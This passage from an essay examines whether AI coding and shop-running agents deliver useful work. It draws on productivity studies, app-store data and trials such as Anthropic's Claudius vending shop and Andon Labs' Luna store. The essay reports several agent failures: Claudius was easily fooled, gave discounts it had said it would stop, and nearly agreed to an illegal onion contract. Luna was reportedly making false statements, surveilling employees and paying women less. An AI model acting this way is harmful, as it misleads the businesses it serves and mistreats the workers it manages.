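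All 27 were repairs, the easier half of what IgniteTech promised. A report that an email program crashes provides most of what is needed to judge a fix, since everyone agrees that the program shouldn't crash. A request for a new feature can mean several things, and the requester may not want any of them after seeing the result. Other vendors don't claim to do without people either. Atlassian, which sells software for managing programming work, advertises agents that do everything leading up to a change, while developers decide whether to merge it.

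GFI's system also found problems nobody had reported. While testing one fix, it found an unrelated defect, recorded and repaired it, and sent the customer the corrected version. While investigating another customer's slowdowns, it found three more causes and opened a ticket for each. These cases show that an agent can take modest initiative beyond the request when the evidence is in the code or the logs.

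Another design lets every user have a different program. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* describes NanoClaw, a personal assistant of about 500 lines that uses a model to add the connections its user asks for, such as one to a messaging service. The related OpenClaw has about half a million lines and many of these connections built in. NanoClaw's users get what they ask for without anybody judging whether others want it too. But a security hole in one version may or may not exist in the others, and nobody can fix them all at once. IgniteTech avoids this by keeping one product for all customers, which is why it needs a blueprint and someone to decide the hard cases.

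The people worst served by software may not complain or give any other feedback. An agent could fulfil every request from a clinic's receptionists without improving attendance.

### Agents that run shops

At level 4, the agent has to find a problem worth solving. The best-documented trials in which an AI chooses what to offer people involve shops instead of software. Unlike the coding cases, they test whether the agent can work out what people want and will pay for. They are still easier than level 4 because people had already picked the business and customers could tell the agent what they wanted.

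In 2025 Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Anthropic's chat system. The measure of its performance was the shop's balance, which fell over time.

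Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it responded to demand once someone asked for something. When an employee jokingly requested a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius began stocking "specialty metal items". It also started a service for ordering unusual goods in advance, at an employee's suggestion.

Many of Claudius's mistakes had little to do with misunderstanding what customers wanted. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Somebody asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point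 and announced an end to discounts, but was offering them again within days.

Claudius misread people when it gave discounts, because it treated haggling as a request for help. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led the agent to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a model can be too attentive to what people say they want. A coding agent with the same habit would build every feature a customer mentioned, including ones that interfered with the software's purpose.

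Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes better results with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The business largely stopped having weeks that lost money, and it expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had better tools for research and for tracking customers. One of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which made the prices higher and the waits longer, but more realistic. The improvement seems to have come more from better records and procedures than from insight into customers, although the newer models may have contributed too.

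Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, like the builder and critic that could agree on a faked bathroom picture.

Claudius was still easy to fool. During a vote on the new boss's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. After more prodding, it announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Most customers don't try to cause trouble as Anthropic's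 staff did, but an agent that takes requests from the public will meet some who do, so it has to work out why people are asking as well as what they are asking for.

Anthropic writes that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", with people delivering goods and getting the agents out of trouble with customers. A person also checked every purchase. About six months later, in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) described the experiment's premise as an agent running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". Readers of that article alone would not learn how much help the agents had needed.

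Andon Labs later opened a full shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. This project is closer to level 4 because Luna had much more freedom to choose what to sell. Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a boutique with "mediocre home decor", where Luna handled stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

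KTVU also mentions muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) adds lower pay for women and repeated candle orders, and suggests that Andon Labs may mostly have wanted publicity. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists false statements about the shop, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan, but an AI wrote that summary.

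The shop had not made a profit by late April, which is normal for a new business. Luna predicted that it would make one within three months, but the founders thought that was unlikely.

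## Data from coding agents in everyday use

Case reports mostly describe projects that worked. Records of everyday use also include projects that failed or that nobody opened, so they give a better idea of whether making code easier to produce has led to more software that people want.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used its AI tools. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code while the developer types; supervised agents, which edit and run code while the developer watches; and unsupervised agents, which take a task, work alone and return a pull request.

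Developers often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active a year earlier and had opened a pull request on the matching date. They went back a year because many developers active at the same time as the adopters were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. When they repeated the analysis for two non-AI tools, the effects were much smaller.

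The table shows how much developers' weekly output had grown 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program for other people to use.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as many |
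| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The headline figures come from the last column. Coding activity, counted in commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%.

The 30% is a rough figure. The last column adds up the other three, although the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The figure includes nothing for unsupervised agents, which can't publish a release themselves. It also covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, which leaves out most of the sample, including anyone who published a first program with an agent's help. A minor update to an old program counts as much as a new program. But the gains shrink sharply between code and release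 for both autocomplete and supervised agents, so the pattern is probably real.

### New apps and their users

More releases don't necessarily mean more people use the software. Demirer and colleagues also counted the new apps that appeared each month in four online stores. For three of the stores, they added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings in Apple's store and by downloads in the other two.

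| Store | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 | Total early use of new apps | Share of new apps with hardly any users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Flat | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Flat | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before agents | Rose from 18% to 31% |
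| SourceForge | No clear change | No clear change | No data | No data |

"Hardly any users" means fewer than ten ratings in Apple's store, 100 downloads in Google's or ten in Chrome's. The figure for Apple's store was already 79% in January 2025, before coding agents spread, so most human developers were failing to find users too.

Demirer and colleagues take the rising share of ignored apps as evidence that people aren't finding new apps that suit them better, but the counts leave some room for doubt. If the share of ignored apps in Apple's store has stayed at 86%, the number of new apps that reach ten ratings has gone up by at least a third, from 10,500 (21% of 50,000) to 14,000 (14% of 100,000). A niche app with 15 happy users would also barely change the store's total.

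Still, twice as many new apps have attracted about the same total use. This might be because developers don't know what people need, or because testing, review and publicity take as long as ever. The most valuable new software might be for its makers' own use and never reach a store. Or users may need more time to find the new apps.

### Private software and slow starts

This study covers only public projects and public stores, so it would miss much of the software that people build for themselves, such as the hospital app for radioactive seeds or a nurse's shift planner. Demirer and colleagues also left out developers with no earlier activity, and tools such as Replit and Lovable, which are mainly for people who don't program. When they checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025, it had found only 24.2% of the people who used GitHub's unsupervised agent. Most of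 the others presumably worked only on private projects.

The title of *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) suggests that customers may build software themselves. Public data shows some signs of this. Since early 2025, people have started new GitHub projects faster than the trend of the previous six years would predict. But Demirer and colleagues also found that many projects, and even whole accounts, seemed to have been created only to try out a coding tool.

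Private software could be a large benefit that nobody has counted, but it can't explain why the extra apps that reached the stores found so few users.

A delay could explain that. Agents that edit and run code became widely available only in February 2025, and the store data end in May 2026. An app usually needs several versions to suit its users, and people also have to hear about it. If delay is the reason, apps launched in late 2026 and 2027 should attract more early use than those from 2025. The stores are also crowded. The space in search results and recommendations doesn't grow with the number of apps, so each new app may get less attention even if it is as good as the older ones. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish this effect from a fall in quality.

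### Human effort at every stage

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose output at one stage grows by a factor of *G*, and human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of:

(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the two parameters behind this formula to fit the autocomplete results. The exponent of −3 means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

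Autocomplete multiplies lines of code by 3.28. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives 1.54 for the number of files, and putting each result back in gives 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The measured factors were 1.51, 1.36, 1.11, 1.14 and 1.10. The fit is good, though a good fit is easier to get with two adjustable parameters for five numbers.

If code became free and unlimited, *G*⁻³ would fall to zero, and after five rounds releases would still rise by only about 9%, the same as with autocomplete. Supervised agents have already raised releases by 20%, so they must be doing more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues think the agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The limit in the model should therefore rise as agents take over more of the stages.

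The model doesn't distinguish between kinds of human effort, so reviewing a change, testing it and finding out what users want would all affect the numbers in the same way. Telling whether review is what holds software back requires looking inside a company.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company sells a customer-support platform and put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

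The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Hardly anything changed when the email went out, but each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising over months of use.

He and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, and one of those gains could be due to chance.

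The developers don't seem to have split changes into smaller ones to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests grew 1.8-fold overall, 2.1-fold for new features and 2.6-fold for bug fixes. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones introduced by AI. They conclude that the developers weren't gaming the target, but say their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

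Review did come under strain, as the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

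These data only partly support the idea that review is the bottleneck. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but the company still more than doubled its output because it merged more changes without human review. Human review therefore limits output only while a company requires it.

Dropping some of the review didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality, as the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed about the same. But that measure would miss a slow build-up of code that nobody understands, which Naur warned about.

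### What a merge shows

At this company, AI-written pull requests were as likely to be accepted as other pull requests of similar size by the same author. Acceptance shows only that a colleague or an automatic reviewer let the change into the company's code. Most reviewers check whether a change does what it is supposed to do and doesn't break anything, but a feature can pass both checks and still be of no use to customers.

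Human review has also become weaker. In METR's test, maintainers who reviewed carefully would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in ordinary open-source work, developers and AI now produce many pull requests together, and most of these close without explicit review. About two thirds of them came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and projects approved these people's contributions faster than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for pull requests that people wrote alone.

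He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra code was useful, because their data don't include how many customers used the new features or whether customers complained less.

### The share of code that AI writes

AI companies prefer to report how much of their own code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic admits that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

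The share of code written by AI has been much lower at other companies, though those figures are older. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put its share at about 30% in April 2025, and that Salesforce had given a similar figure. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that AI wrote all of his code, while the company's own estimate at the time was between 70% and 90%. These claims all come from companies that sell AI, and the companies may count differently. For example, a line that an agent drafted and an engineer rewrote could be counted as written by either.

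Even an accurate figure for the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much more gets done. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Most of the AI's code presumably replaced code that people would have written themselves.

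Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure covers AI development, where engineers are their own users and have little need to find out what strangers want.

### When people step in

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. The figure covers roughly the first half of 2026. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, and an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded.

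Somewhat under half of the successful tasks needed no intervention, which is a lot for work that would take a skilled person half a day or more. But this figure excludes failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded with more intervention.

OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions were for. Correcting a file path and changing the aim of an experiment would both count. The same report has some indirect evidence, because OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Nearly every kind has grown since January 2026, but high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of the text. People at OpenAI set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The fraction probably understates how much agents influence those decisions, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

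In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. A summary on the site jc-aiwiki reports that new users turned on automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with at least 750 sessions more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual.

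Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and does so twice as often as people interrupt it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. In the experiments on shortened bug reports, models almost never asked unprompted. The two settings differ in many ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that models have improved, but it suggests that developers can build the habit of asking into an agent.

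gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's study, partly reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. If so, some interventions come from caution, and their number will fall as trust grows even if the models stay the same.

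Liu and colleagues come closest to describing what people add. Their small sample of real sessions suggests that agents could have found about half of it in the project. If so, agents could avoid many interventions by investigating better, without any new insight into people.

The average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, according to an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Some of that time is probably spent waiting.

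### Deciding what to build

In nearly all of these data, people chose what to build, including the apps in the stores and the company's new features. If the new apps miss what users need, the developers who chose to build them made the mistake. The store figures may therefore support the need premise, but they don't show whether an AI with the same information would have chosen better or worse.

Some sellers of coding agents agree that deciding what to build is slow. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, has an interest in saying that agents can do everything. But Takumi Masai, who runs its Japanese subsidiary, told the Japanese technology site @IT in November 2026 that AI writes good code when the specification is clear. He said people still spend a great deal of time working out what customers want, what to do first and how to handle exceptional cases, and that checking the results has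 become slow too. He expects people to keep defining requirements, using their knowledge of the field, and judging the quality of what AI produces.

He gives no measurements of that time, and his account partly serves his company's interest. Cognition sends its own specialists to customers' offices to plan how the customers will use Devin, so it can also sell help with the slow part.

Cognition's figures are also hard to reconcile. The company says that writing code takes only 20% of the time spent on software development, so by Brooks's formula, a tool that made coding instant would speed up the whole job only 1.25-fold. Yet it also says that the number of pull requests it merged grew 18.2-fold between November 2025 and August 2026 while its engineering staff only doubled, which is about a ninefold increase per engineer. Either agents have sped up much more than the coding, or the number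 of pull requests is a poor measure of finished work. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the second is at least part of the explanation, since their company's pull requests exceeded its capacity to review them.

None of these studies measured how many hours developers now spend on requirements. He and colleagues counted only activity in the company's code, so they missed the meetings and design work where engineers settle most requirements. One hint in their data is that managers gained the most from AI, with their pull requests rising about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers at most levels. The data covered only 42 managers, many of whom had been writing very little code. But managers often decide what a team should build, and AI apparently made it easier for them to build some of it themselves.

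Masai also described customers who didn't struggle to work out what they needed. Japanese companies told him they had postponed or given up many projects because they lacked staff and had to rely on contractors. One customer, Mizuho Securities, was using Devin on more than 85 projects and reported that typical tasks took 50% to 70% less work. Companies with a backlog like that already know a good deal about what they want, so cheaper code can help them immediately, but the developer of a new app for strangers doesn't have one.
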